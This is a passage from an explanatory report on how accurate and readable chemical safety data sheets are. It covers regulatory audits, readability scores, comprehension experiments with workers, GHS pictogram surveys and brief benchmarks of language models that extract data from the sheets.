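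Taken alone, that result is much worse than the European one, but the reviewers counted very small faults. Section 9, on physical and chemical properties, had faults in 98% of sheets. In about three-quarters of them the problem was relative density, where the supplier might have omitted a reference temperature or written "specific gravity" instead. In half, it was the description of the odour, for which the reviewers did not accept "mild" or "pungent". About 69% of the sheets broke the rule on units of concentration, for instance by giving "% by weight", which the reviewers considered insufficient. Health Canada's *Safety data sheets and labels for workplace hazardous products*, a page on its later compliance reviews, classes typing errors, minor formatting errors and questions of phrasing as "administrative", the least serious kind of fault.

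Other breaches would matter to someone holding the container. The standard precaution on protective equipment reads "Wear protective gloves/protective clothing/eye protection/face protection", and suppliers are supposed to pick the items that apply. This statement was faulty in 62% of the sheets, often because the supplier had left in all the slashes, so a worker can't tell whether the product requires gloves or a full face shield. The instruction not to breathe "dust/fume/gas/mist/vapours/spray" was faulty in 24% of sheets, typically because the supplier had not chosen which of these applied. Godard listed the use of authoring templates among the common themes, and these phrases look like template text that nobody edited.

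Section 4, on first aid, had the lowest breach rate of the first eleven sections, but 52% of the sheets still had at least one breach there.

The reviewers assumed that every hazard classification was correct, so the audit didn't test whether the sheets listed the right hazards. A supplier who wrongly classified a poison as harmless but filled in every other field properly would have done very well in the audit.

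ECHA's 2019 review of 197 sheets found similar vagueness. According to Ho and Tenkate's summary, 20% of the sheets omitted recommended uses and 66% omitted uses the supplier advises against. In 34%, the section on handling and storage was too generic to address the hazards and precautions in section 2. "Store in a cool, dry place" is reasonable advice for almost any product, so a worker learns very little from it about a particular product.

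### Wrong classifications and missing warnings

Checking whether a sheet is accurate, and not just complete, requires evidence from outside the sheet. Few audits have done this. The BlueGreen Alliance, an American coalition of trade unions and environmental groups, ran a pilot study of health warnings missing from data sheets. The Alliance campaigns for stronger protection from chemicals, so it has an interest in finding gaps. A pilot can also show only that gaps exist, not how common they are across the market. Checks like this are still necessary, because the Canadian reviewers took the accuracy of the sheets for granted.

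In an ECHA project on classification and labelling, European inspectors found that 17% of mixtures were wrongly classified and 33% wrongly labelled, according to Ricardo's *REF 14 starts in 2026*. Ricardo is a consultancy writing for companies that may need help with compliance. It applies the results to all mixtures on the EU market, but inspections of selected products usually can't support such a broad claim. Still, if the true rate of wrong classification is anywhere near 17%, a worker can't safely assume that the hazard statements in section 2 are correct.

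The most recent inspections compared data sheets with the notifications that suppliers of hazardous mixtures in Europe must send to poison centres. These notifications state what a product contains, so that a doctor treating a poisoned patient can find out quickly. Inspectors in 18 countries checked 1,597 mixtures between January and June 2025. ECHA's *Forum report of the pilot project on the enforcement of the notifications* (2026) found that the notification did not match the data sheet for 17% of the mixtures, especially on ingredients and toxicity, and did not match the label for 13%.

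A mismatch means that at least one of the documents is wrong, but doesn't show which one. Most of the products were for consumers (83%, with some overlap), while data sheets are mainly for businesses, so the rate for workplace chemicals could be higher or lower. Small and medium-sized companies complied with the requirements under inspection in 59% of cases, and large ones in 58%. This is evidence against the common explanation that bad paperwork comes from small firms lacking expertise, though small firms may have to work harder for the same result. At ECHA's 2025 webinar, speakers said that some smaller companies had stopped selling products because they could not prepare a compliant sheet.

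Suppliers seldom face heavy penalties for errors in a sheet. In the 2023 inspections, most cases ended with written advice, some with fines or administrative orders, and a few with a referral to prosecutors. Suleiman explained that inspectors first try to help suppliers fix the sheet. An earlier project on exposure scenarios and the sheets that contain them led to 665 enforcement measures, 69% of them verbal or written advice and 4% fines, according to ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers*. Light penalties could help explain why the same faults recur, but none of the projects compared strict and lenient enforcement.

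All of these inspections checked only the sheets themselves. In ECHA's next project on workplaces, inspectors will check whether employers carry out the measures that the sheets recommend, according to Freyr's *ECHA announces next EU-wide REACH enforcement project focused on worker chemical safety*. The inspections will take place in 2027, and a report will follow in 2028.

### How a reading-grade formula works

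A correct sheet is of little use to a worker who can't read it. The cheapest way to estimate how hard a text is to read is a readability formula, which turns the length of the words and sentences into an American school grade. One of the best known is the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The standard GHS hazard statement "May cause damage to organs through prolonged or repeated exposure" is one sentence of 10 words and 17 syllables, or 1.7 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.7 − 15.59, or about 8.4, so a pupil somewhat past the start of eighth grade, aged about thirteen or fourteen, should be able to read it.

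If the organ is the liver and the danger comes from the vapour, a plainer warning would be "This can harm your liver if you breathe it in day after day". It is longer, at 13 words, but has only 15 syllables and scores at grade 3.1. The shorter words account for the whole drop, because the extra length alone would have raised the grade by about one. Hazard statements have fixed wording, though, so suppliers can lower the grade only in the sections they write themselves, such as first aid and storage.

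The formula doesn't measure meaning. "Fatal if swallowed", "Toxic if swallowed" and "Harmful if swallowed" each have three words and five syllables, so all three get 5.2, although they describe different degrees of danger. "Safe if swallowed" gets 1.3, the easiest score of the four, and would get the same score on a bottle of poison, where it would be false and dangerous.

Punctuation can also distort the reading grades that software gives data sheets, because much of the text is in fragments. The instructions "Wear protective gloves", "Wash hands after handling" and "Store in a closed container" score grade 3.7 with a full stop after each. If the supplier lists them without full stops and the software reads the list as one sentence, the same twelve words score 6.8. For a forty-word list of properties in section 9, length alone would add 15.6 grades if the software found no full stop. Software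 that treats every line as a sentence makes a table of technical terms look easier than it is.

### The reading level of Canadian sheets

Ho and Tenkate, researchers at Toronto Metropolitan University, used an online calculator to apply four such formulas to the text of 45 Canadian sheets dated 2019 or later. They had drawn 50 sheets at random from a national database and kept one per manufacturer.

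For whole sheets, the mean grade was 9.6 on Flesch–Kincaid, 10.7 on the SMOG index, 11.0 on the Gunning Fog index and 13.7 on the Coleman–Liau index, a spread of four school years for the same text. Coleman–Liau counts letters, while the others count syllables, and long chemical names may have raised its score. The researchers knew that fragments and numbers distort these scores, so they also scored sections 4 to 7 separately, where suppliers write instructions in full sentences.

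| Text | Lowest mean grade | Highest mean grade |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sheet | 9.6 | 13.7 |
| First aid (section 4) | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| Fire-fighting (section 5) | 10.7 | 15.3 |
| Spills (section 6) | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| Handling and storage (section 7) | 9.0 | 13.2 |

Under guidance for health materials, a reading level of grades 6 to 8 is acceptable and grade 5 or below is better. All the means are above that range. The means for the four sections of instructions are similar to those for the whole sheet, so fragments alone can't explain the result. First aid is the easiest part on every measure given here. The section on spills is about as hard as the one on fires, which is less reassuring because trained crews fight most serious fires, while the person who knocks over a container is usually an ordinary employee.

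Ho and Tenkate knew of only one earlier study that had scored data sheets this way. In it, Sinyai and colleagues (2018) scored three sheets and found average grades of 8.8 on SMOG and 10 on Flesch–Kincaid. The two studies' Flesch–Kincaid results are close, but three sheets is a very small sample.

School grades don't correspond directly to adult reading levels. Ho and Tenkate also cite a 2008 estimate that understanding a data sheet takes literacy at level 4 or 5 on an international five-level scale, which only 19.5% of working-age Canadians had reached. That estimate predates the sixteen-section format in Canada and concerns the whole document. An employee looking up which gloves to wear doesn't need to understand the toxicology.

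### Suitability scores

A readability formula doesn't measure layout, pictures or whether the advice makes sense. Ho and Tenkate assessed these with the Suitability Assessment of Materials, a 22-item checklist designed for patient leaflets. For each item, a rater gives two points for "superior", one for "adequate" and none for "not suitable", and leaves out items that don't apply. The score is the share of possible points. If 16 items apply to a sheet and it earns 10 of the 32 points, it scores 31%. A score below 40% counts as not suitable for readers with low literacy, and a score of 70% or above counts as superior.

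The average score was 30.2%. Of the 45 sheets, 39 fell into the lowest band, six were adequate and none was superior. The format partly explains these scores. Every sheet failed the item on scope because a data sheet addresses several audiences at once, and a supplier can do little about that while the law requires one document for everybody. Every sheet also failed the item on summaries because none reviewed its key points. The rules on compulsory headings seem to work, since 98% of the sheets were rated superior for signposting. But two-thirds of the sheets failed on vocabulary and two-thirds on writing style, which the rules mostly leave to the supplier.

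A patient leaflet is an odd standard for a technical document, so the researchers adapted the checklist. They removed items that did not apply and added questions about the content of particular sections, many of them about whether one section agreed with another. On this version, the average score rose to 38%, just below the cutoff for adequate. 22 sheets were adequate and 23 were not suitable.

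The new questions produced the most troubling results in the study. In 56% of the sheets, the first-aid instructions did not properly address the hazards stated in section 2. The advice on protective equipment did not properly address them in 49%, and the handling and storage instructions did not fit the stated precautions in 44%. If the sheet for the cleaning fluid in the earlier example listed "Harmful if swallowed" in section 2 but covered only splashes in the eye in section 4, someone who had drunk the fluid would not find out what to do, even if both sections were complete and easy to read.

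It is uncertain how often this happens. Ho and Tenkate report that Health Canada's reviewers also looked for first-aid instructions that didn't fit a sheet's own warnings, and found them in about 17% of their 188 sheets. That is less than a third of the rate in Ho and Tenkate's smaller study, though both seem to describe the same fault in the same country a few years apart. The two studies used different samples and standards. Government reviewers were recording breaches of a regulation, while Ho and Tenkate were judging whether the advice was good enough to help a reader. They scored the sheets separately and settled their differences by agreement. They acknowledged that this method is subjective and that they had not asked the checklist's original designers to validate their changes to it. The lower figure is probably the safer estimate for outright contradictions.

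## Experiments that test workers with a sheet in hand

Reading grades and checklists can only predict whether people will understand a sheet. Since about 1990, a few researchers have tested workers directly by giving them a sheet and asking questions about the chemical. In the main studies, workers could consult the sheet while answering, so poor memory can't explain their wrong answers. Workers typically understood about two-thirds of the information. In the one study that gave a separate figure for health information, they understood less than half of it.

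Sattler and her colleagues, in their 1997 review for OSHA, defined understanding a warning as knowing enough to take the action it calls for. Most of the tests below use a lower standard. The reviewers also noted that chemical workers may understand a warning that puzzles firefighters with the same schooling, because the two groups have different experience.

### Factory workers and printers

OSHA commissioned one of the early tests, by Kolp and colleagues (1993). They scored 100 randomly selected sheets with SMOG, a readability formula that Ho and Tenkate later used, and found that the sheets averaged about a twelfth-grade reading level. They then chose sheets near that average so that unusually easy or difficult writing would not distort the results. About 100 unionised factory workers in Maryland answered questions about how the substance enters the body, what kind of harm it does, how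 to avoid the harm, and where to go for more help.

Kolp and colleagues reported that the workers could not understand about a third of the information. According to the 1997 review for OSHA, the workers understood about 60% of it, so the "two-thirds" figure was rounded from the start.

Even 60% is probably too high for the workforce as a whole. The workers volunteered knowing that the study would test their reading, so people who read poorly, or whose first language was not English, would mostly have stayed away. Sattler and her colleagues estimated that 22% of American adults were functionally illiterate at the time. If 22% of a workforce scored 20% on the test and the rest averaged 60%, as the volunteers did, the overall average would be about 51%.

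One group of workers also read an International Chemical Safety Card, a short summary that NACOSH had considered not detailed enough to replace a full sheet. On average, they understood the card better than the sheets. The card was shorter, had a different layout and scored a grade lower on the SMOG readability scale, so the result doesn't show which of these differences helped.

The Printing Industries of America, a trade association, had reported a similar figure in 1990. It tested master printers, who averaged 13.9 years of schooling, on 27 sheets with an average reading grade of 14. Printers with at least fifteen years of education understood only 66.2% of the information, although they had more schooling than that reading grade required. The association concluded that extra schooling did not significantly improve comprehension. The printers probably struggled with the chemistry and toxicology,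 which general education doesn't teach, and shorter sentences alone would not have solved that problem.

### One chemical in three formats

Neither study could isolate the effect of format. Phillips (1997), in *The efficacy of material safety data sheets and worker acceptability*, addressed this by presenting the same chemical, at the same reading level, in three formats: the sixteen-section ANSI sheet, the forerunner of the GHS sheet; a form of the type OSHA had offered to manufacturers; and the International Chemical Safety Card. Phillips and colleagues (1999) later published the experiment as a journal article.

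Phillips selected 160 of the 824 union workers at a large American national laboratory. They came from eighteen crafts and included painters, carpenters and truck drivers. All took a ten-question test on the chemical without a sheet, and then took it again in four randomly assigned groups of 40. Three groups had a sheet the second time, each in a different format, and the fourth had none. The fourth group was needed because people may do better the second time just from having seen the questions.

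All three formats significantly improved the workers' scores, but about a third of the information still did not get through. The card ranked first, the OSHA-type form second and the ANSI sheet last, with no significant difference between their total scores. There were significant differences on particular questions, which Sattler and her colleagues summarised for OSHA:

| Subject of the question | Significant difference |
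|---|---|
| Immediate and long-term health effects | Card better than the OSHA-type form |
| Fire | Card and OSHA-type form both better than the ANSI sheet |
| Spills | OSHA-type form better |
| Any subject | ANSI sheet never significantly better |

The fire-fighting result is a problem for the ANSI format, whose designers had put that information near the front for use in emergencies. The ANSI sheet may have contained more text to search, which could explain the result.

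These union workers were better prepared than most, since about 95% had received training on data sheets and their first language was English. Even so, 39% said the sheets were difficult to understand, and a third found the format confusing.

### What groups of forty can detect

The meaning of "no significant difference" depends on how large a difference the experiment was able to detect. With n workers in each group, the smallest true difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

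(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n)

standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For groups of 40, the answer is 0.63.

Suppose the workers' gains on the ten-question test had a standard deviation of two questions. Phillips could then reliably detect an advantage of about one and a quarter questions. An experiment of this size would miss a true one-question advantage of the card over the ANSI sheet about four times in ten, and a half-question advantage about eight times in ten. Reliably detecting the half-question advantage would take about 250 workers per format. Correcting for Phillips's three comparisons between formats raises the detectable difference from 0.63 to about 0.72 standard deviations.

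The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that any of the three formats is far better than the others, but the card could still be better by enough to matter to an employer.

Some of the differences on single questions could be due to chance. If each of the ten questions carried a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. But differences appeared on several subjects and none favoured the ANSI sheet, which is harder to put down to luck. Phillips recommended caution about adopting the ANSI structure widely until there had been more tests, and OSHA made the sixteen headings compulsory fifteen years later.

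### Petrochemical workers in three countries

*An international assessment of the comprehensibility of material safety data sheets (MSDSs)* (Conklin, 2003) tested 117 employees of one multinational petrochemical company, 39 each in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Of the people approached, 82% took part, so poor readers staying away probably biased this sample less than it did Kolp's. The workers took a test before and after receiving a sheet, and the second was comparable to an open-book test.

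Workers understood about two-thirds of the information overall but less than half of the information on health. If, for example, three in ten questions had been about health and workers had got 45% of those right, they would have needed about 76% on the rest to reach two-thirds overall. Workers can therefore average two-thirds by doing well on storage or fire-fighting, even if they have a poor understanding of what the chemical does to the body.

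Conklin chose the three countries because each had its own system of hazard communication. American suppliers could lay out a sheet as they liked, Canada required nine headings and the European Union required sixteen. He found no significant difference in comprehension between sheets written under the three sets of rules. Sixteen compulsory headings may still have helped a little, because with about 39 readers per set of rules, his study, like Phillips's, could have missed a real difference. Many American suppliers may also have been using the ANSI headings voluntarily by then, which would have made the sheets more alike than the laws were.

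Comprehension did, however, differ significantly between workers from different countries. They all worked for the same company, and differences between the documents apparently did not explain the gap. Training, schooling or local safety practice might explain it, though Conklin found no significant effect of education, age or experience. The result suggests that an employer influences comprehension at least as much as the committee that designs the form.

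The workers considered the sheets satisfactory for protecting themselves, whatever they thought of the layout and writing. People who miss a third of the information evidently don't always notice. Lehto (1993), also reviewed by Sattler and her colleagues, found similar confidence in a study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Chemical workers rated how well they understood 63 standard phrases, and the average rating for nearly every phrase was between "understand completely" and "understand mostly". The workers may have been right, since these were short phrases rather than whole sheets, but self-ratings can't show which phrases someone has confidently misunderstood.

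### Why two-thirds keeps recurring

The printers, the Maryland workers, the laboratory crafts and the petrochemical employees all scored between about 60% and 67%. These scores are the share of a researcher's questions that workers answered correctly, not the share of any data sheet that they understand. Harder questions would have lowered the scores. Guessing can also raise a score. If every question had offered four choices, a worker who knew 56% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored 67% on average.

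The studies' results probably agree largely because their samples were similar. Most participants were experienced employees who could read English and worked for organisations large enough to train them. The studies also asked about similar matters, such as health effects and precautions. They do support the more limited conclusion that literate workers with the sheet in front of them still get a substantial part of it wrong.

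How much a crew misses as a group also depends on whether its members miss the same third of the information. If each of three workers independently has a one-in-three chance of missing a point, all three will miss it only once in 27 times, and somebody can usually correct the others. If nearly everyone misses the point, the whole crew probably will too. Conklin's result on health information suggests that such points are common. Health hazards are also what workers are least able to discover for themselves, because slow liver damage, unlike a spill, is not visible.

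An open-book test can give credit for finding a phrase without understanding it. A worker can copy a glove's breakthrough time of thirty minutes into the answer without realising that they must change gloves before then. In an experiment that Sattler and her colleagues described for OSHA, Main, Rhoades and Frantz (1994) asked people about an extremely flammable floor adhesive that carried a flame symbol. Most people know that a flame means fire, but fewer than 40% gave the flammable vapour as a reason to ventilate the room. Only 4 out of 100 said they would keep the product away from pilot lights, the most frequently documented cause of accidents with such adhesives.

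The tests also score answers by whether they agree with the sheet, which may be wrong. Kolp and colleagues (1994) asked an expert panel to check 150 randomly selected sheets. Only 11% were accurate on all four of health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. A worker could therefore get full marks when tested on some of these sheets and still use the wrong protective equipment.

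Real accidents are harder than tests in some respects. A worker may have a chemical in their eyes and may have to find the right sheet, while participants in these studies were uninjured and had the sheet in hand. In a laboratory task, Magurno and Wogalter (1994) found that significantly fewer people complied with warnings when they were under time pressure and being evaluated by another person. Everyday work can also be easier than a test. An employee who handles one solvent every day can ask colleagues or a supervisor, may have years of practice, and may need only a few lines of the sheet. The two-thirds figure therefore can't be converted into a probability that a worker will act safely.

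All of these sheets predate the GHS, and newer ones may be somewhat easier to read. The recent Canadian sheets that Ho and Tenkate scored averaged a SMOG grade of 10.7, compared with about grade 12 in Kolp's sample. But the GHS leaves most of the toxicology section's wording to suppliers, so there is little reason to assume that workers now understand the health information much better. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol et al., 2008) found that studies consistently linked complex language and poor presentation to low comprehension. The GHS's fixed headings deal with only part of the presentation.

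### Adding pictograms

In *Comprehension of hazard communication*, Boelhouwer, Davis and colleagues (2013) tested pictograms, one of the features that the GHS introduced. In two experiments, they compared text-only data sheets and labels with versions that also had pictograms. Some were hazard pictograms, like those the GHS prescribes, and others illustrated precautions. The participants included workers, experts and people with no experience of chemicals.

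Adding pictograms made a statistically significant difference in some conditions but not all. The clearer benefit was speed, as people answered questions faster when the sheets or labels had pictograms. This would be valuable during a spill, provided that the answers are right as often as before. Readers who see a skull and crossbones know at once that the product is poisonous, but the GHS uses the same symbol for poisons that people swallow, breathe in or absorb through the skin. Someone who reads only the symbol may therefore protect the wrong part of the body.

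Boelhouwer raised the possibility of such a trade-off between speed and accuracy in his earlier dissertation, *GHS in the USA* (2010). The pictograms improved accuracy for physical hazards but not for health hazards, which Conklin's workers had understood worst. This difference is plausible, because a raised risk of cancer is harder to draw than a flame.

Professionals scored higher than inexperienced users in the dissertation, but they may not have learned more from the sheet, since experts can often answer from prior knowledge. Phillips and Conklin accounted for this by testing people before they saw a sheet. An employer deciding what to give a new recruit would learn more from the inexperienced users' results than from an average that includes experts.

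### Rearranged and multimedia sheets

Research on consumer products suggests that the position of a warning can strongly affect whether people read and follow it. According to the review for OSHA, Frantz (1992) moved instructions from a separate section on precautions into the directions for use. The share of people who read them rose on average from 37% to 89%, and the share who followed them rose from 48% to 83%. More people complied than read in the first arrangement, so some must have taken the precaution without reading the instructions. A supplier cannot place warnings this way in a data sheet, which has no directions for a particular job, but an employer who writes instructions for the job can put each warning at the step where it applies.

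Rewriting alone has had less effect. In *A Computer-Based Training Course for Assessing Material Safety Data Sheet Comprehension*, Moore (1994) rephrased a computer course on data sheets into three versions that differed in how closely each idea followed from the one before. He gave each version to eight people from industry and found no significant difference in results between the versions.

*Effective communication of chemical hazard and risk information*, a report for HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, compared multimedia data sheets with conventional text ones. Participants saw both kinds on a computer, so the comparison was not simply between screen and paper. The researchers also measured behaviour and exposure to the chemicals, which the comprehension tests did not.

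Creely (2006), in *Communication of hazard and risk information using computer multimedia safety data sheets*, describes in detail what are evidently the same studies. Fourteen embalmers received one of the two kinds of sheet for their formaldehyde-based fluids. Their knowledge increased, and at the first follow-up more of the multimedia users had improved than of the others. Their use of protective measures barely changed, mainly because they were already using all those available. Their exposure to formaldehyde fell slightly, with no significant difference between the two kinds of sheet.

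The other study took place in a laboratory, where 24 members of the public worked with a solvent-based paint they had never used before. Both kinds of sheet increased their knowledge, but the multimedia version was more effective in getting them to wear masks, wash their hands and ventilate the room. Exposure to solvents fell in both groups, and again the difference between them was not significant. A new sheet seems more likely to change the behaviour of beginners than of people with settled habits, though the two studies also differed in product and setting.

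These samples are very small. The table applies the formula from Phillips's experiment to each format comparison, assuming the researchers divided their participants evenly. The formula is slightly too optimistic for the smallest groups.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference detectable 80% of the time (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips: three sheet formats | 40 | 0.63 |
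| Conklin: sheets under three national rules | 39 | 0.63 |
| Creely: painters, multimedia or text | 12 | 1.1 |
| Moore: three versions of a course | 8 | 1.4 |
| Creely: embalmers, multimedia or text | 7 | 1.5 |

With a difference of 1.5 standard deviations, the average embalmer with the better sheet would do better than about 93% of those with the worse one. Few changes to a document could have an effect that large. The lack of a significant difference in exposure is therefore almost no evidence that multimedia sheets fail to reduce it.

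### Software that answers questions from the sheet

An AI assistant could spare workers much of the searching that an open-book test requires. A worker could ask which gloves to wear and get a one-sentence answer in plain language, or in their own language. In *Chatbots for Occupational Health and Safety*, Robelski, Dietz and colleagues (2025) describe such uses, including answering questions and preparing information materials, and give advice on interpreting the answers safely. The article classifies possible uses and does not report a trial with workers.

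*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) tested the software without workers, by having four language models copy information from data sheets into a fixed set of 235 fields. The best combination of model and instructions got 84% of the fields right, short of the 90% the researchers considered necessary for reliable use. It missed 14% of the information on the sheets. Where a sheet had no information for a field, it filled in something anyway 11% of the time. A worker given an invented answer might not go back to the sheet, as they would if the answer were blank.

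The more than 50,000 extracted fields that the paper refers to came from only ten sheets, which the researchers ran through 21 combinations of model, instructions and file format. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were several generations old when the paper appeared in June 2026, so current ones would probably do better. The 84% is not comparable with the workers' two-thirds, because copying "nitrile rubber" into the correct field is easier than knowing when nitrile gloves will fail.

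*ChEmREF* (2025) tests language models on tasks closer to an emergency, covering 1,035 hazardous materials. The best models correctly answered 63.9% of multiple-choice questions from chemical safety and certification exams. Another language model graded their recommendations for responding to an incident, such as how far to evacuate, at 52.7%. These results date from November 2025 and probably also understate what current models can do. The materials came from an emergency guidebook and a chemical database, so the scores don't measure how well a model would answer when given the supplier's own sheet.

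A more accurate model would not necessarily leave workers better informed. They might ask the wrong question, or accept a wrong answer they would have caught by reading the page themselves. The assistant's answers would also reflect any mistake in the sheet. Phillips's design would suit a trial that used the same chemical, tested workers before and after, and randomly assigned them to the sheet alone, a one-page card, or the sheet with an assistant. The researchers would need to score health questions separately, count confident wrong answers as well as correct answers, and recruit several hundred workers instead of 160.

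## The United Nations comprehension test and field surveys of workers

The open-book studies had no common test, so their scores are hard to compare. The testing method in the GHS's annex could provide one. A team at the University of Cape Town developed it for the ILO's working group on hazard communication, mainly with workers and consumers in developing countries in mind. A United Nations draft of September 2002 describes how it works.

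### The eleven modules

| Module | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Focus group | Local people discuss the words, colours and rating scales, so that testers can adapt the later modules | 60–120 |
| 2. Interview | Participants describe their schooling and work; testers check their eyesight and colour vision | 30–45 |
| 3. Labels and sheets | Participants recall a label, explain it, rank the danger to themselves and to a spouse or child, and find the matching data sheet | 45–75 |
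| 4. Ranking | Participants rank signal words, colours and symbols by severity | 75–105 |
| 5. Symbols and text | Participants match symbols to hazards, with and without added words | 20–30 |
| 6. Label layout | Testers vary the size, border and position of the symbol | 20–30 |
| 7. Pesticide pictograms | Participants explain pictograms and find hazards on a pesticide label | 20–30 |
| 8. Data sheets | Participants find and explain information in sheets with different layouts | 45–75 |
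| 9. Simulation | Participants handle a chemical while testers watch | 30 |
| 10. Closing interview | Participants describe their training; testers see whether a brief explanation improves their answers | 30–45 |
| 11. Group exercise | Other workers answer together, in groups of six to ten | 120–180 |

Modules 2 to 10 would take one person five to eight hours. The method's designers preferred that everyone take all of them, but they let testers divide the modules among participants. One combination they suggested, modules 2, 3, 8 and 10, covers data sheets and takes two and a half to four hours.

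A panel that includes employees, employers and researchers decides in advance what counts as a correct answer. A partly correct answer contains some of the meaning but not enough for the person to act safely. The worst kind of error is a "critical confusion", in which someone understands the opposite of the intended meaning. For example, a worker might see the corrosion symbol, which shows liquid falling on a hand, and think the product is for washing hands.

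### Testing a data sheet and watching behaviour

Module 8 measures understanding of a data sheet in four ways. Participants interpret the sheet's information on health hazards and judge how well other people would understand it. They explain a hazard statement to a third person, and a tester scores the explanation. They also say what they would do when using the chemical.

The testers then work out how closely the four measures agree. A worker might correctly explain that a vapour damages the liver but not plan to open a window, which a test of comprehension alone would miss. Another might plan sensible precautions without being able to explain the reason for them. The module also records which parts of the sheet people read and in what order, and compares different ways of organising the information. A country could therefore use it to test the sixteen-section order against an alternative.

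Module 9 gives participants a task with a chemical, because what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. Testers watch whether participants consult the label and the data sheet before and during the task, put on protective equipment, and take other hygiene precautions. The labels vary in whether they carry the word "Danger" and in the size of the skull and crossbones. Some data sheets list health hazards under a clear heading, while others put the same facts under regulatory information. Testers don't reveal the purpose beforehand, because people would probably be more careful if they knew someone was checking their safety habits.

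The method recommends 100 people from each main group of workers for this module, or about nine for each of the eleven versions of the materials. The designers accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%, which makes real differences easier to detect. Even so, testers comparing two versions could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. If they pooled the versions and compared fifty people who saw "Danger" with fifty who did not, they could detect differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more.

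The method also proposes retesting the same people after one month and after twelve months, to see what they have retained and whether they have benefited. Retention matters because a worker may have read the sheet long before a spill. But the first test also teaches participants, who spend hours thinking about labels and have the symbols explained to them in module 10. Without a comparison group that skipped the first test, a good score a year later could be due to the testing as much as to the labels.

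### Who takes part, and whether a country must run the test

The United Nations test method excludes university students because researchers had already studied them extensively and they don't represent the people who handle chemicals. It calls for testing farm workers, other workers, transport staff, managers, emergency responders and consumers. It also calls for separate groups of people who can't read, whom an ordinary open-book test would leave out.

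The annex only recommends the test and lets users choose the modules that suit local needs, so a government can adopt the whole GHS without testing any workers. The symbols didn't have to pass the test either. *South African farm workers' interpretation of risk assessment data expressed as pictograms* (Rother, 2008) reports that nobody piloted the GHS pictograms before the system was adopted.

### Four surveys of workers

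The Cape Town researchers used a version of their test in 2003 on 402 South Africans, of whom 315 worked in industry, transport or farming and 87 were consumers. Sathar (2015), in *Demographic determinants of chemical safety information recall in workers and consumers*, describes the survey method. Interviewers questioned people face to face in a language they spoke. The labels described real chemicals under invented brand names, so that knowing a product would not help anyone do better. The team chose companies from Chamber of Commerce lists but recruited farms and consumers wherever it could get access.

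For *Analysis of the Comprehensibility of Chemical Hazard Communication Tools* (2010), Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues interviewed 150 people at 25 Malaysian companies, using a shorter six-module version of the test that took about 90 minutes. They described their sample as industrial workers, but only 37% were workers. The rest were managers and supervisors, in nearly equal numbers.

In Zambia, Banda and Sichilongo (2006) surveyed consumers and people in agriculture, transport and industry. Sathar reports that they measured comprehension by asking people to rank signal words, symbols and colours by the danger each implied. This is a doubtful measure, because someone can know that a skull signals more danger than an exclamation mark without knowing what either means. In the same survey, 85% of consumers failed to explain the symbols, as did 67% of people in agriculture, 63% in transport and 31%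 in industry.

Miller adapted a later UN version of the test for an online survey of 422 Americans. All said they had worked with chemicals and received safety training. On average, they answered 71% of the questions correctly.

### Which symbols people recognise

The Malaysian respondents had to explain each symbol in their own words. Nearly all (99.3%) understood the flame, but only 27.3% understood the gas cylinder. Just 28% understood the symbol for oxidisers, a flame over a circle, and nearly half thought it meant "flammable". A worker who made that mistake would keep an oxidiser away from sparks but might store it next to a solvent, even though oxidisers can make other materials burn more fiercely.

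Ta and colleagues compared these results with two standards for safety symbols. Only the flame and the skull and crossbones met the American standard, which requires 85% correct answers. Seven of the nine symbols met the international standard, which requires 67%.

The published South African figures seem to conflict because they count different answers. *Chemical Hazard Communication Comprehensibility in South Africa* (London, Dalvie and Rother, 2012) reported 98% for the skull and crossbones and 93% for the flame, counting correct and partly correct answers together. Sathar gives the figures for fully correct answers, which are 81% and 61%. If both counts cover the same people, about a third of them only partly understood the flame, which by the test's own definition is not enough to act safely. The exploding bomb scored 54%, and none of the other nine symbols in the survey got more than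 half.

Sathar, Dalvie and Rother (2016), in *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, print both sets of figures without explaining the difference. They also give "more than 5%" as the level of understanding for the corrosion and gas cylinder symbols. In the summary by London and colleagues, that 5% is the rate of critical confusions, where people took a symbol to mean the opposite of what it does.

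The review also gives two figures for the share of workers who had received safety training, about 60% in one place and 48% in another. The 48% may refer to all 402 respondents, which would be about 193 people. If none of them were consumers, they would make up 61% of the 315 workers. London and colleagues do report that less than half of all respondents had received any such training in their current jobs, and that only 34% had received training on labels.

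More recent surveys have found that workers understand the same symbols well and the same ones poorly. Mehrifar, Ramezanifar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, tested 68 cleaners at four hospitals in Tehran. For nine of the eleven symbols, fewer than 85% of answers were correct, even though the questionnaire printed each symbol's meaning beside it. Taskingul, Kiran and Emerce (2024), in *Comparison of Health Complaints, Occupational Risks, and Occupational Health Practices*, surveyed 608 staff at a Turkish hospital. The table compares the share of correct answers in the four surveys, using the stricter South African figures.

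| Symbol | South Africa (2003) | Malaysia (2010) | Tehran (2022) | Turkey (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | 61% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Skull and crossbones | 81% | 94.7% | 77.9% | – |
| Exploding bomb | 54% | 69.3% | 70.6% | – |
| Corrosion | 50% or less | 76.7% | 77.9% | – |
| Flame over circle | – | 28.0% | 51.5% | – |
| Exclamation mark | – | 73.3% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Gas cylinder | 50% or less | 27.3% | 38.2% | 14.8% |

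The years are when the interviews took place, except for Malaysia, where the year is when the study was published. The Tehran figures for the exclamation mark and the gas cylinder are uncertain, because the numbers for the individual hospitals add up to 44% for each symbol, not the totals printed in the article. At 44%, they would still be the two least understood symbols.

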